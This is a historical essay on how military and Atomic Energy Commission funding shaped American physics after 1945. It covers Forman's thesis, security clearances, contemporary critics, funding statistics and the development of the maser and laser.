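# Military patronage of postwar American physics and its effect on physicists' risk judgments

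## Who paid for American physics after 1945

In the decade after the Second World War, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paid for almost all academic physics in the United States. The AEC was a civilian agency, but it built and tested the country's nuclear weapons from 1947, and most historians group it with the Department of Defense as one of the "defence agencies". According to figures from the historian Paul Forman, cited in a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, these agencies supplied 96 per cent of the money in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. Lasting support from a body that has its own uses for the results is called patronage.

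Physicists who depended on this patronage also designed weapons, advised presidents on them and told the public how dangerous the weapons were. Historians have therefore argued over whether the money changed what physicists studied and whether it made them slower to question the weapons.

### Before 1940, and the war

Lee DuBridge (1955), in *The American Scientist*, described university science before the war as "respectably independent poverty". DuBridge had run the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later headed the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He recalled that before 1940 only a handful of physicists had ever visited the Navy's offices in Washington, and nobody would have understood the phrase "classified research".

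Before the war, the money came mostly from private foundations, as the historian Charles Weiner explained in *Physics Today and the spirit of the Forties* (1973). In 1928 a Rockefeller-funded board gave $6 million for the 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain. In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation promised $1.15 million for a giant cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, at Berkeley. Most work was far cheaper. In his 1981 retrospective, *Physics funding*, Emanuel Piore remembered experimenters building their own apparatus with the help of a mechanic and a glass blower.

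The independence DuBridge described had limits, because even before 1945 the foundations that funded physics had uses for its results. Weiner notes that they liked cyclotrons partly because the machines made radioactive isotopes for medicine. After 1945 the patrons were far richer and wanted military strength, and a physicist who disliked their terms had few others to turn to.

Postwar funding followed arrangements set up during the war. Two new federal bodies, under the engineer Vannevar Bush and the Harvard president James Conant, signed research contracts with universities. MIT developed radar, Caltech worked on rockets, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory for the Army's Manhattan District. Piore wrote that by the middle of 1942 almost nobody was left in the universities to do physics unconnected with defence. Young physicists got used to large budgets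 and to working in teams with engineers.

Physicists also began planning for postwar growth well before the fighting stopped. In *Physics Between War and Peace*, Peter Galison (1988) describes the plans of Harvard's physicists, which he found in the university's archives. In December 1944 Edwin Kemble was proposing new theorists, $30,000 a year to run a cyclotron and an interdisciplinary science centre costing up to $2 million. He justified the growth to Conant partly by "our future national safety", so some physicists were already using the military's arguments before the Navy came to offer contracts.

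### The patrons after 1945

After the war, the universities kept their wartime ambitions but had only their pre-war incomes, while the armed services and the Manhattan District still had unspent appropriations. Piore, who was there, said that the government never openly debated whether to pay for university research and left almost no documents explaining why it did. He credited the decision to the civilian secretaries of the military departments and to senior officers who had worked with physicists during the war.

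Congress created the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in 1946, outside the Navy's military chain of command. According to Weiner, by November 1948 it was spending $20 million a year on about 500 unclassified university projects in the physical sciences, with nuclear physics receiving the largest share. Professors with ONR contracts did not have to promise a weapon. Piore, who directed the programme, explained at the time that the Navy wanted a broad base of knowledge for later applied research.

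The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan District's laboratories and, as accelerators grew larger, paid an increasing share of the cost of building them. The Army, Navy and Air Force also signed joint contracts with MIT, Columbia and Harvard. One of these contracts supported Edward Purcell's detection of hydrogen gas in space, which was far removed from weapons research.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) was meant to be the civilian alternative. Bush proposed such a body in 1945, but quarrels over how to run it delayed its creation until 1950. Its first director, Alan Waterman, came from ONR with several colleagues, so for some years NSF also operated much like ONR. Its appropriations stayed modest until the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, accordingly dates the period when defence agencies were the main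 patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957. Some physics was funded privately. The University of Michigan, for example, raised private money for a nuclear research fund, the Phoenix Project. According to Physics Today's *Cold War science* (2016), the fund supported the invention of the bubble chamber, a detector that makes particle tracks visible.

### How the money reached a physicist

Agencies usually funded research through contracts with universities. In the early years, an ONR officer talked informally with other physicists and then used his own judgment to choose whom to support. Many contracts paid for a whole laboratory, and its head decided how to divide the money. Piore preferred this system to the later one of review by committees of fellow scientists, which he thought slow and hard on beginners. Under laboratory-wide contracts, a junior physicist relied on a professor for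 Navy money and might never meet anyone in uniform.

National laboratories offered salaried posts and the use of machines that no single university could afford. Private contractors and universities ran the AEC laboratories outside civil service rules, and DuBridge thought the AEC laboratories were much better than other government laboratories at attracting good young people. Nine universities managed Brookhaven, on a former Army base on Long Island, for unclassified research. They kept its permanent staff small so that visitors and their students could use the equipment. Even at Los Alamos, physicists did not necessarily work on bombs. One physicist recalled in the magazine Inference that he received no secret information or instructions when he arrived there, and passed the time on a physics problem of his own, which the head of the theoretical division encouraged him to write up.

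Physicists also had ties to the military and the government as advisers. In a Summer Study, first tried in 1948, a few dozen leading scientists spent two or three months on one defence problem. Physics Today's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* traces the DEW Line, the chain of radar stations across the Arctic, to one of these studies, and reports that their proposals sometimes went against the military's wishes. From 1951 a Science Advisory Committee gave a few physicists access to the White House. Others consulted for pay. The physicists who founded nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light behaves in matter, moved between secret work for defence contractors and open research at their universities. But advisers gained access more often than income. DuBridge pointed out that scientists often received nothing for advising the government, and called the work a "burdensome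 patriotic duty".

A physicist could therefore work for a university, in a laboratory funded by ONR, while also doing a few days of paid consulting a month for a contractor. A study that records only affiliation, meaning the employer, will miss the ties to ONR and the contractor.

Federal money reached many physicists while they were still students. The GI Bill paid the tuition of returning veterans, and ONR intended its contracts to support graduate teaching as well as research. DuBridge estimated in 1955 that about half of the country's active research physicists had earned their doctorates after Pearl Harbor, and so had never known the field without military money. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about the same generation. Time's *The Danger of Importance* reports that he told an audience at Wabash College that the war effort had swept up young men who were not yet in a position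 to work freely on their own.

### What a security clearance gave, and how one lost it

A security clearance is government permission to see secret information. Without one, a physicist could not design weapons, read secret reports or sit on the panels that discussed them. Sometimes even unclassified research required clearance. The physicists John and Hildred Blewett needed it for such work when Brookhaven invited them to join its staff in 1946. According to a review of *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), a history of scientists and anticommunism, the FBI questioned them at length about their politics and acquaintances.

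DuBridge described the procedure in 1955. Investigators collected information, often of unknown reliability, about a person, and an official or a committee then decided whether to trust him. The latest list DuBridge had seen gave 21 grounds for refusal. One covered any behaviour or associations suggesting that a person was "not reliable or trustworthy". DuBridge asked what that could mean, how serious a casual acquaintance with one former Communist was, and whether it mattered when someone had joined an organisation or why he had left it. The standards also changed, so people who had served competently during the war were disqualified afterwards without having done anything new.

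A physicist who lost his clearance could usually still teach and publish, but he could no longer work on weapons or advise the government. This happened to Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, in 1954. Researchers doing unclassified work also came under suspicion. DuBridge described how the Public Health Service, fearing a congressional committee, dropped certain researchers from its medical research grants, usually without telling them why.

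### The warnings of 1946 and 1947

Scientists saw the problem with military funding almost at once. In October 1946 the physicist Philip Morrison told a public forum of the *New York Herald Tribune* that half of the papers at a recent American Physical Society meeting in Berkeley had support from one of the armed services, and that some schools got 90 per cent of their research money from the Navy. Morrison had carried the plutonium for the first test bomb from Los Alamos to the test site, and Time's *What the Physicist Saw* places him on the Pacific island of Tinian on the days of the atomic bombings of Japan. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, reproduces his speech from a later history of the atomic scientists.

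Morrison granted that the Navy's contracts covered all kinds of work, and he did not accuse it of giving orders, but he feared that science would be "bought by war on the installment plan". The services would be generous for a while, then find that the new weapons did not justify the cost. They would shrink their budgets and start writing results and particular weapons into the small print of the contracts. By then physicists could not refuse, because their field needed reactors and accelerators that no university could afford.

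Morrison's forecast was wrong about funding, since defence money for physics grew for years afterwards. The history that quotes him claims that things turned out as he foresaw, only faster, but it then describes secrecy spreading through the universities, which is a different complaint. ONR's 500 unclassified projects are evidence against any sweeping claim about secrecy. Morrison's account of dependence holds up better. It doesn't require pressure from the patron, only a scientist who has no other way to keep working.

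Wiener objected to how results were used. A researcher on a guided missile project at an aircraft company had asked him for a paper he had worked on for the government during the war. He refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* published as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that after Hiroshima, handing over scientific information was no longer innocent, and that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He admitted that the company could get the paper from the government anyway. He also conceded that restricting his own work was a kind of censorship, but he would not accept censorship in which he had no part. He said he did not expect to publish anything further that might do damage in the hands of militarists.

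In *Pure Science*, an article in a Trotskyist newspaper, James Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable but asked where it would end. Nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will have a military use, so Wiener's rule seemed to require suppressing all of them. Fenwick also thought Wiener was wrong to blame the generals, because scientists had first brought nuclear fission to the attention of the Army and Navy. This is a fair objection, and it counts against any account in which the military simply took control of an innocent profession.

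The physicist Arthur Roberts put the worry more lightly in a 1946 song, "Take Away Your Billion Dollars", in which a lone researcher rejects a gigantic accelerator that all the generals approve. *Physics Today* printed it in November 1948, in the same issue as Piore's description of the ONR programme.

Military support had defenders as well. The physicist Louis Ridenour took the side of the services in *Military support of American science, a danger?* (Ridenour and Einstein, 1947), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Piore, who had helped to run the programme as an official, later recalled that professors said what equipment they needed, the services bought it, and everyone understood that the aim was to advance research. He was unlikely to find much wrong with a programme he had helped to run, but the contracts he lists do include a good deal of physics with no evident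 military use.

DuBridge, who had done defence work for 15 years, admired the way most military agencies treated basic science. He wanted other agencies to spend more on it, without the military spending less. He objected to relying on military agencies because he feared that subjects without military relevance would be neglected, that research would be cut first when budgets fell, and that secrecy would gradually increase. He also thought that tying basic science to a practical end misrepresented it. These objections all concern research, not the possibility that physicists who depended on military money might come to think differently about weapons.

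### What a patron could do to judgment

Whether the military influenced what scientists studied is a separate question from whether it influenced their judgments about weapons. Wartime military work fed directly into Wiener's theories of communication and control, yet he condemned guided missiles without reservation. A physicist could also choose every research topic freely and still grow comfortable with the bomb after years among people who built it.

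The second question is about risk judgment, which is what a scientist believes about how large and how acceptable a danger is. This may differ from what they say in public. A patron could affect belief or speech in five ways, and each should leave different evidence.

If people who dislike weapons work never join a weapons laboratory, or soon leave it, its staff will agree with one another even though nobody has changed his mind. If this kind of selection is at work, staff should have held their opinions before they were hired and kept them afterwards, and those who left should hold different views from those who stayed. Dissent's *Arms and the Man* described the pressure behind this selection during the Cold War: so many jobs depended on military money that if many scientists had refused it, they would have had to leave science. But that pressure also keeps doubters in the laboratories.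 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, joked that almost all the scientists who had protested in 1945 came back to government research within months because it was too exciting to miss. According to the history that quotes him, most had no other way to stay in their profession. On either explanation, the laboratories took back many people with misgivings, which would have made selection weaker than it looks.

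Physicists who censor themselves still have misgivings but don't voice them. If this happened, their public statements would differ from their private letters or anonymous answers, and they would tend to speak more freely after retiring or once a contract had ended. They may want to protect their access to power as much as their funding. A writer in The New York Review of Books says that Oppenheimer took care not to jeopardise his access to power, and declined to contest attacks on the political reliability of other scientists. The writer is making a judgment about Oppenheimer's motive, which his silence alone cannot prove.

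In motivated reasoning, a scientist weighs evidence to favour a conclusion he has a stake in, often without noticing. He believes what he says, so his public and private views match. The signs would be opinions that shift after a tie to a patron begins, and shift most where the data are thin. Researchers cannot use a one-time survey to distinguish this from selection, because both produce employees who sincerely agree with their employer. They would need records of the same people over time, or an experiment that randomly assigns who has a stake in the conclusion.

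Cleared scientists might also have had a legitimate reason to disagree with outsiders, because they had seen secret measurements and intelligence that the outsiders had not. If this explains a disagreement, opinions should depend on what people had read, pay should make little difference among those who had read the same things, and the disagreement should narrow when the secrets come out. The secret information could make insiders either more or less frightened. Outsiders cannot check the claim until the documents are open, which makes it convenient for insiders. Insiders did not see everything either, as the idle physicist at Los Alamos found.

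Punishment is the easiest of the five to document because it was recorded in files. If it was at work, people who dissented about weapons should have lost clearances and grants more often than equally prominent people who did not, and their colleagues should have become quieter after each well-known case. Motives are hard to separate here too. In 1953 a national newsletter accused Morrison of having one of the worst pro-Communist records in academic life. He was both a critic of nuclear weapons and a man of the left, and his accusers did not need to distinguish between the two. *Philip Morrison*, a later profile by Anne Eisenberg, describes him as holding one of MIT's highest professorships and still campaigning for arms control. A few cases like his could have silenced many physicists or very few, and only evidence of how other physicists behaved afterwards would show which.

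These mechanisms could produce errors in either direction. A scientist who depended on a weapons programme had reason to think its tests harmless, but he had just as much reason to overestimate the Soviet threat, since a larger threat justified a larger budget. Defence money also did not always reward enthusiasm for weapons. Piore recalled that geophysics boomed because President Eisenhower accepted his science advisers' recommendation to open talks with the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear tests, and somebody had to work out how to detect underground explosions.

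## What the counts of money, papers and degrees show

In his 1987 article, Forman counted almost anything in American physics that left a record, from the membership of the American Physical Society to the papers read at its meetings, but he concentrated on money. The MIT historian David Kaiser (2020), summarising the article in a lecture, says that funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years, from just before the war to the early 1950s. That is average growth of about 24 per cent a year, which doubles funding about every 3.2 years.

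Even after adjusting for inflation, funding rose by a factor of 20 to 25 between 1938 and 1953, according to Hecht's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*, a chapter in a history of optics. Hecht describes this as growth in military support, but Piore recalled that government research funds were negligible before the war. If so, a 25-fold increase would still have left military support small, so the factor probably describes physics funding from all sources.

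The defence agencies' share rose from 96 to 98 per cent between 1949 and 1954, even though NSF existed by then, but other patrons may also have increased their funding. If the total kept growing at its average rate, it nearly tripled in those five years, and money from everyone else grew by almost half even as its share fell from 4 per cent to 2, because defence funding grew much faster.

### Was the AEC's money military?

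A count made at the time shows how much these percentages depend on classing the AEC as a defence agency. McMillen, acting head of the physics programme at NSF, used contract records and interviews with agency officials for *Government Support of Basic Research in University Physics Departments 1952-53*. He found that physics departments received $17.1 million in federal money for unclassified basic research in the year to June 1953. The AEC supplied 55 per cent of it, the Office of Naval Research 27 per cent, the Air Force 7 per cent, the Army 4 per cent and all other agencies together 7 per cent.

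By Forman's definition, defence agencies paid 93 per cent, a little less than in his own figures. The two counts probably cover different work. McMillen left out classified research, which would have raised the defence share, and private and university money, which would have lowered it.

The AEC makes a much bigger difference. McMillen calculated that the total without the large accelerator programmes was $8.1 million, so accelerators took about $9 million, nearly as much as the AEC's whole contribution of $9.4 million. The table shows the defence share calculated in four ways from his figures, assuming that only the AEC and the armed services paid for large accelerators.

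| Treatment of the AEC and accelerators | Defence share, year to June 1953 |
|---|---|
| All AEC money counts as defence | 93% |
| Accelerator money left out of the total | about 85% |
| Accelerator money counts as civilian | about 40% |
| All AEC money counts as civilian | 38% |

So a historian can more than halve the military share by counting accelerators as civilian. There is a case for doing so, since the research was unclassified and studied particles with no evident use in a weapon. By 1969 the Defense Department itself had stopped funding high-energy physics because it no longer saw any relevance to its needs, as its research director explained in a letter quoted in Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*.

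But the AEC planned its accelerators partly for reasons a civilian science agency would not have had. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser 2020), a set of lecture slides, quotes an AEC memo of July 1951 that based the number of machines on the number of nuclear physicists who wanted to use them. Assuming five physicists to a machine, the AEC should build two a year for as long as "the international situation remains roughly as at present". In 1948 the AEC's scientific advisers had said that one accelerator in the billion-volt range was enough for the science, but the AEC built two to protect physicists' morale. It seems to have valued keeping physicists content and available during the Cold War at least as much as the research itself.

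For the study of risk judgment, the more useful figure is 93 per cent, which counts all of the AEC's money. The agency that paid for particle accelerators also tested the bombs and judged the hazards of the tests, so physicists who used its money depended on a body with a stake in weapons. The figure is less suited to measuring how much physicists worked on military problems, because an accelerator was not a weapons project.

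### What "basic research" covered

McMillen defined basic research as research aimed at increasing scientific knowledge, and applied research as research aimed at practical uses. He admitted that he had included some contracts that were more applied than basic, and left out some applied contracts that contained basic work. He estimated the error in his total at 5 or 10 per cent.

Earlier figures are less reliable. Komons's official history, *Science and the Air Force* (1966), says that in 1947 the Air Force did so little basic research that it saw no need to account for it formally in its budget. Figures based on different definitions are also hard to compare. In 1955 a subcommittee of the Hoover Commission, which was reviewing the organisation of government, put the Defense Department's entire spending on basic research at $20 million a year, according to Physics Today's *Defense Department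 Research* (1955). Weiner reports the same sum for the Office of Naval Research alone in 1948, for the physical sciences only. The subcommittee probably used a narrower definition, since the whole department is unlikely to have spent no more in 1955 than one of its offices had seven years before.

At the end of the 1960s, the Pentagon was either a large patron of basic physics or not a patron at all, depending on how basic physics was defined. Physics Today reported in February 1970 that the Defense Department had spent an estimated $236 million on basic and applied physics in fiscal 1969, including materials science, electronics and computing. That was about seven times the roughly $32 million NSF had spent, but NSF's figure covered only basic physics and left out those subjects. When the magazine asked how much of the Pentagon's money went to basic physics, Donald MacArthur, a deputy research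 director, replied that NSF meant knowledge for its own sake, and "By that definition we don't have any." He preferred to count research that somebody else would use to solve a problem, which came to about $39 million, slightly more than NSF had spent.

MacArthur had reason to choose his words carefully, because Congress had just barred the department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Officials who had once encouraged professors to describe their work as pure now had to ask project managers for a written statement of the work's military use. A grant's label in either period is therefore weak evidence of what the research was for.

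### How the share fell in the 1960s

Despite these uncertainties, the balance clearly shifted toward the civilian agencies. In McMillen's count, the three armed services had spent more than five times as much on university physics as all the civilian agencies combined. On MacArthur's narrower definition, the Pentagon and NSF were nearly equal by 1969. The comparison is rough, since MacArthur's figure was not limited to universities and neither figure includes the AEC. The balance changed because NSF's budget grew after Sputnik and because NASA, founded in 1958, began to pay for university departments of space science.

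Senator Mike Mansfield, who championed the new restriction, thought the shift had not gone far enough. He calculated that the Pentagon's request for fiscal 1970 included $311 million for academic research in all subjects, compared with $277 million for NSF. The Pentagon replied that his figure included a good deal of applied research, much of it classified.

Whether to count the AEC's money as military remained a problem after the Department of Energy inherited its accelerators and bombs. A bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, AIP (1996), gives the average shares of federal money for academic physics between 1993 and 1995. The Department of Energy supplied 40.8 per cent, NSF 27.4, NASA 18.3 and the Defense Department 12.3. Forman's rule would put the defence share at 53 per cent, while counting only the Pentagon's money would put it at 12. On either rule, physicists had larger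 civilian patrons than any that existed in 1954.

### MIT's budget

Kaiser charts MIT's operating budget from 1945 to 1970 in constant dollars, separating sponsored research from education and general costs. The budget fell briefly when the wartime radar laboratory closed, then grew exponentially for most of two decades. Full-time graduate students at MIT, once a small minority, came to outnumber undergraduates.

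The chart is good evidence that outside contracts changed MIT's scale, but it does not reliably show how much any one physicist depended on the armed forces. Sponsored funding was not all military, and MIT's budget covered far more than physics. It included engineering laboratories such as the Instrumentation Laboratory, which MIT gave up in 1972 after faculty and student protests over military research at universities. MIT was also not a typical university.

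### Doctorates and papers

The number of physicists also grew quickly. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, Kaiser (2012) used national records and found that the annual number of physics doctorates doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, compared with every 13 years before the war. He says in his lecture that physics grew twice as fast as all other fields combined.

That pace is less extraordinary than it sounds. Doubling every 1.7 years for six years means an 11- or 12-fold rise. Hecht gives about 150 doctorates a year just before the war and about 500 in 1951, so output in 1945 must have been near 45, and about half of the doublings only brought physics back to its prewar level. Engineering and psychology grew almost as fast, with physics outpacing them by just 12 per cent, even though psychology had little to offer a bomb programme. The GI Bill was filling classrooms in nearly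 every subject, and women's share of physics doctorates fell from about 4 per cent in the 1930s to 2 per cent in the 1950s, which fits a boom made up largely of returning servicemen.

Between the late 1930s and the early 1950s, physics funding rose 20- to 25-fold while the number of physics doctorates awarded each year rose three- to fourfold, so there was roughly five to seven times as much money for each new physicist. The number of papers also grew more slowly than funding. Hecht reports that the annual number of abstracts in the journal *Physics Abstracts* grew by 12 per cent a year from 1945 to 1971, doubling about every six years.

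Physics doctorates levelled off at 500 to 600 a year for most of the 1950s, then climbed to about 1,600 by 1970. Universities with doctoral programmes in physics increased from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970. This second surge in doctorates is better evidence of the effect of government policy than the first. In Britain, physics doctorates grew at exactly the same rate as doctorates in general during the decade after Sputnik, and in Canada they grew more slowly. In the United States, the National Defense Education Act of 1958 paid for about 1,750 graduate fellowships a year, when the country had been producing only about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

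Physicists had helped to win that money with a misleading statistic. Nicholas DeWitt, a Harvard researcher whose centre the CIA secretly funded, had compared Soviet and American degrees. Officials and newspapers concluded from his work that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. DeWitt had included many warnings with his tables, and as Kaiser points out, the ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined. In physics, the United States was ahead by two to one. Yet Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, repeated the ratio to journalists and on the radio. His handwritten notes indicate that he did not know where it came from.

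This is a small, well-documented case of a leading physicist overstating a Soviet advantage when the error served his field's interests. It does not show that those interests caused the error. The CIA and newspapers repeated the same number, and Bethe's notes suggest carelessness more than deliberate exaggeration.

The boom ended abruptly. According to Kaiser, physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47 per cent by 1980, compared with 8 per cent for all fields. Hecht puts the fall in physics at 37 per cent. The American Institute of Physics' placement service had 514 jobs for 449 applicants in 1963 and 53 jobs for 1,053 applicants in 1971. Pentagon auditors had begun to doubt that basic research on campus was worth the money, and the government had ended draft deferments for graduate students. But history doctorates also fell, by 39 per cent, though historians had never depended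 on Navy contracts. Military cuts can therefore explain why physics was hit hardest, but not the whole decline.

### Dependence, choice and belief

The counts show that academic physics depended on defence agencies more heavily around 1950 than before the war or after the mid-1960s. Most physics departments could not have replaced the money they received from the Pentagon and the AEC. At Columbia, $250,000 a year from the Army Signal Corps supported a staff of 20, nearly as many graduate students and summer pay for several professors. The Pentagon, however, could have dropped university physics with hardly any effect on its budget. In 1955 the Defense Department was spending about $1.4 billion a year on research and development, and the Hoover subcommittee's figure of $20 million for basic research was less than 2 per cent of that.

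It is much harder to infer from the totals what physicists would have done with other money. McMillen found that 64 per cent of the federal funds went to nuclear physics and 10 per cent to solid-state physics. He wrote that this pattern was difficult to compare with what physicists wanted to study, but presumed that it reflected their wishes. Forman later argued that military money had redirected the field. The percentages fit both views because they don't distinguish physicists who chose nuclear physics out of interest from those who chose it for the grants. Testing the two views would require the proposals that agencies turned down, or a similar group of physicists with a different patron.

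The totals also don't show what anyone believed about weapons. The most suggestive figure on Kaiser's slides is that in 1953, 75 per cent of physicists who had finished their doctorates with AEC support took jobs with the AEC. That percentage could reflect selection, motivated reasoning or self-censorship, and it can't be used to distinguish between them.

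## Forman's argument that military money redirected physics

In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Forman used his counts of money and people to argue that military patronage changed the direction of American physics between 1940 and 1960, as well as its size. Historians call this the Forman thesis, a name they also give to his unrelated 1971 argument about quantum mechanics and the culture of Weimar Germany. Quantum electronics covers masers and lasers, and Forman returned to the maser in essays of 1992 and 1996.

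### Who was using whom

Forman's argument starts from the armed services' need for new military techniques. They could seldom say in advance which piece of physics would supply one, so it made sense for them to keep many physicists working near the subjects that mattered to them. Albert Weinstein, who managed research on radiation weapons for the Pentagon in the early 1960s, described this aim openly. In his *Physics Today* article "How the Military Responded to the Laser" (1988), the historian Robert Seidel quotes him as wanting enough knowledge to "recognize a potential breakthrough in its very early stages". A patron with that aim can leave professors alone and still get what it pays for, so the freedom that ONR gave its contractors is weak evidence against Forman.

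Forman argued that military money, equipment and contacts made some problems much easier to pursue than others, and that physicists gradually came to see those problems as the important ones. They felt free because they now wanted to do what the services wanted done. Physicists thought they benefited more than the military did, because they had persuaded admirals and generals to pay for research they wanted to do anyway. Forman concluded that the services were using the physicists more than the physicists were using them. His explanation did not require anyone to be corrupt, and Dissent's article on Cold War scientists likewise denied that anyone had bribed them.

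Forman thought physicists' topics changed first, as they moved into fields close to military technology. There they came to prefer perfecting techniques and building devices, a habit he called "gadgeteering". Their idea of good physics changed too, so that a physicist could earn as much respect for making an instrument do something new as for explaining something about nature. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov (2020), in *Convergence in Cold War Physics*, add that Forman found these effects even in open, nominally civilian research. An unclassified project was often the public part of a larger defence project that used the same equipment in the same laboratory.

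Forman's best example of a new topic is microwave spectroscopy, the measurement of which microwaves (the short radio waves used in radar) a molecule absorbs. The field barely existed before 1945, then grew quickly when physicists returned to their universities with surplus radar sets. Forman described it as "created—in every sense—by radar". Yet theorists also had to revise their account of how light and matter interact, and their models of the atomic nucleus, because of its measurements, so a field that owed its existence to the military could still produce fundamental physics. The surplus radar sets would have been available in 1946 whoever paid for research afterwards, which makes it hard to separate the effect of patronage from the effect of the war.

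### The maser

A molecule can have only certain energies. It can absorb a microwave of the right frequency and rise from a lower energy to a higher one. If it is already at the higher energy, the same wave can make it drop to the lower one and emit more radiation in step with the wave. Albert Einstein worked out the theory of this process, called stimulated emission, in 1917. An ordinary gas has slightly more molecules at the lower energy, so it absorbs more radiation than it emits.

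Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, got around this with a beam of ammonia molecules. His group used an electric field to separate out the higher-energy molecules and send them into a metal cavity. There, a weak microwave made the molecules emit radiation that strengthened it. If the molecules supplied energy faster than the cavity lost it, the device generated a self-sustaining microwave. Otherwise it worked as an amplifier. Townes called it a maser, for microwave amplification by stimulated emission of radiation.

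The armed services had several uses for a device like the maser. They wanted waves only millimetres long, which would allow lighter radars and missiles and more secret short-range communication, but the vacuum tubes that generated microwaves had reached their limit at wavelengths of around a centimetre. They also wanted amplifiers that could pick up fainter echoes. Popular Electronics' *Amazing Maser* (1960) reported that masers made radar up to 100 times more sensitive and had made it possible to detect an echo from Venus. The echo from an aircraft weakens with the fourth power of its distance, so a hundredfold gain in sensitivity would roughly triple a radar's range. Navigators who found their position by timing radio signals also needed precise clocks, and a maser could serve as one because ammonia molecules emit at an almost constant frequency.

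But physicists wanted millimetre waves too, because many molecules absorb them. Townes had studied molecules in the 1930s and worked on radar during the war, so he had his own reasons to look for a new source. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, the Office of Naval Research pressed him and other physicists to find one. He had the idea for the maser on a park bench in Washington in the spring of 1951 and developed it at the Columbia Radiation Laboratory, which the Army, Navy and Air Force funded jointly.

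Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, drawing partly on Forman's 1992 essay, recount that the work went slowly. In 1953 the group recast the maser as an amplifier and a spectroscope, so that the graduate student James Gordon would have a thesis even if the device never generated anything. Two senior physicists at the laboratory, Polykarp Kusch and Isidor Rabi, thought success unlikely and pressed Townes to stop. He refused, and in April 1954 Gordon interrupted a seminar to announce that the maser was working.

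The finished maser did not do what ONR had asked for. Townes had first planned to generate 5-millimetre waves, but the maser worked at 1.25 centimetres, a wavelength that surplus radar sets already produced. The pressure to stop came from physicists, and the available equipment probably shaped the result as much as the Navy's request did, so the episode doesn't fit a simple story in which officers chose the research. It fits Forman's claim about devices much better, because for three years a university group worked mainly on getting an apparatus to run and was ready to change its purpose along the way.

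Physicists also found uses for the maser unrelated to war. Townes (2010) recalled having his student Arno Penzias look for hydrogen in interstellar space with a maser amplifier. Penzias found none, but he continued the search at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where he and Robert Wilson detected faint microwaves coming from every direction. Physicists soon recognised them as radiation left over from the Big Bang. Anyone who had worked on that project could reasonably have felt that he was using the Navy for his own research.

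### From the maser to the laser

The laser applies the same principle to light. In *The Birth of the Laser*, Bromberg (1988) used interviews, notebooks and unpublished documents to study why American scientists took up the laser and why they found money for it so easily.

Early in 1957 a member of the Air Force's research office suggested that Townes and his colleagues try for shorter wavelengths. That September Townes realised that visible light would probably be easier to produce than infrared. In July 1958 he applied to the same office for money to build a laser from potassium vapour, and soon received the money. He promised better spectroscopy and practical uses such as measuring lengths, but no weapon.

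Gordon Gould, who had left Columbia without finishing his degree, took his own design to a small defence contractor called TRG. The company asked the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) for $300,000. ARPA was interested in beam weapons and had more money than it could easily spend, so it gave TRG $999,000 for a secret programme. Optica's *The Discovery of the Laser* reports that Gould's past involvement with communists then made it hard for him to get the security clearance he needed to work on the project.

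Theodore Maiman made the first laser at Hughes Research Laboratories with company money, although his supervisor doubted that ruby, the material he had chosen, was very promising. By the end of 1960 physicists had made five kinds of laser, all in company laboratories. If military contracts had decided who succeeded, the first laser should have come from Columbia or TRG, the two groups that held them.

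Hughes's own money came mostly from the military, however, which was the company's only real customer according to Seidel's Physics Today article. Maiman had just designed a lightweight ruby maser for the Army, and he got his first signs of laser action from a ruby left over from maser experiments. IBM, which produced two of the five lasers, had hired Piore from ONR to run its research. Forman's title refers to what lay "behind" the field, which could include connections like these. They are weaker evidence than a contract, though, because few electronics laboratories of the 1950s could have avoided them.

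Bromberg's own explanation treats military money as an important cause, but not the only one. The laser also raised good scientific problems and promised better communications. Companies short of scientists attracted them by letting them choose their research. She adds that many scientists in the Air Force and Navy research offices felt strong loyalty to their disciplines and to the university groups they supported. If the official who approved a grant was himself a physicist who wanted the field to grow, it isn't clear whether the military was using physicists or physicists were using the military.

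### What the services did with the laser

People outside the military quickly found uses for the laser. In December 1961, according to Invention & Technology, doctors at a New York hospital destroyed a retinal tumour with one. The next month, Major General August Schomburg, head of the Army Ordnance Missile Command, wrote in a letter that the laser might be "the biggest breakthrough in the weapons area since the atomic bomb". Seidel opens his article with this letter and says the attitude was pervasive in the services.

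By 1964 the Air Force had counted more than 500 groups studying lasers. The Army gave $2.7 million to 23 universities for optics research, stating that it wanted to encourage "defense oriented" work and train more specialists. This statement is among the most direct evidence of redirection, because in it the Army said which field it wanted to grow and why. But it doesn't show what the 23 universities would have studied otherwise.

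The services had much more success with low-energy lasers than with beam weapons. Soldiers used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and the Air Force dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam less than a decade after the first laser. One beam weapon, a jeep-mounted laser that the Army tested in 1968 for blinding enemy soldiers, fired too slowly to be useful in battle. By 1980 the services had spent $1.5 billion on high-energy lasers and about as much on low-energy ones. That year the government accounted for about 60 per cent of the laser market.

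Some Pentagon officials suspected that researchers were exploiting them. Weinstein wanted to stop radiation weapons from becoming a "glamour wagon" on which people would load questionable programmes. Companies paid for their own laser research until they could find a sympathetic programme manager to fund it. William Culver, whom Townes had brought into a defence research institute, told the Pentagon in December 1961 that the chances of producing enough power for a weapon were much less than even. He still recommended consulting a group of experts, including Townes, who advised ARPA to begin a high-priority programme.

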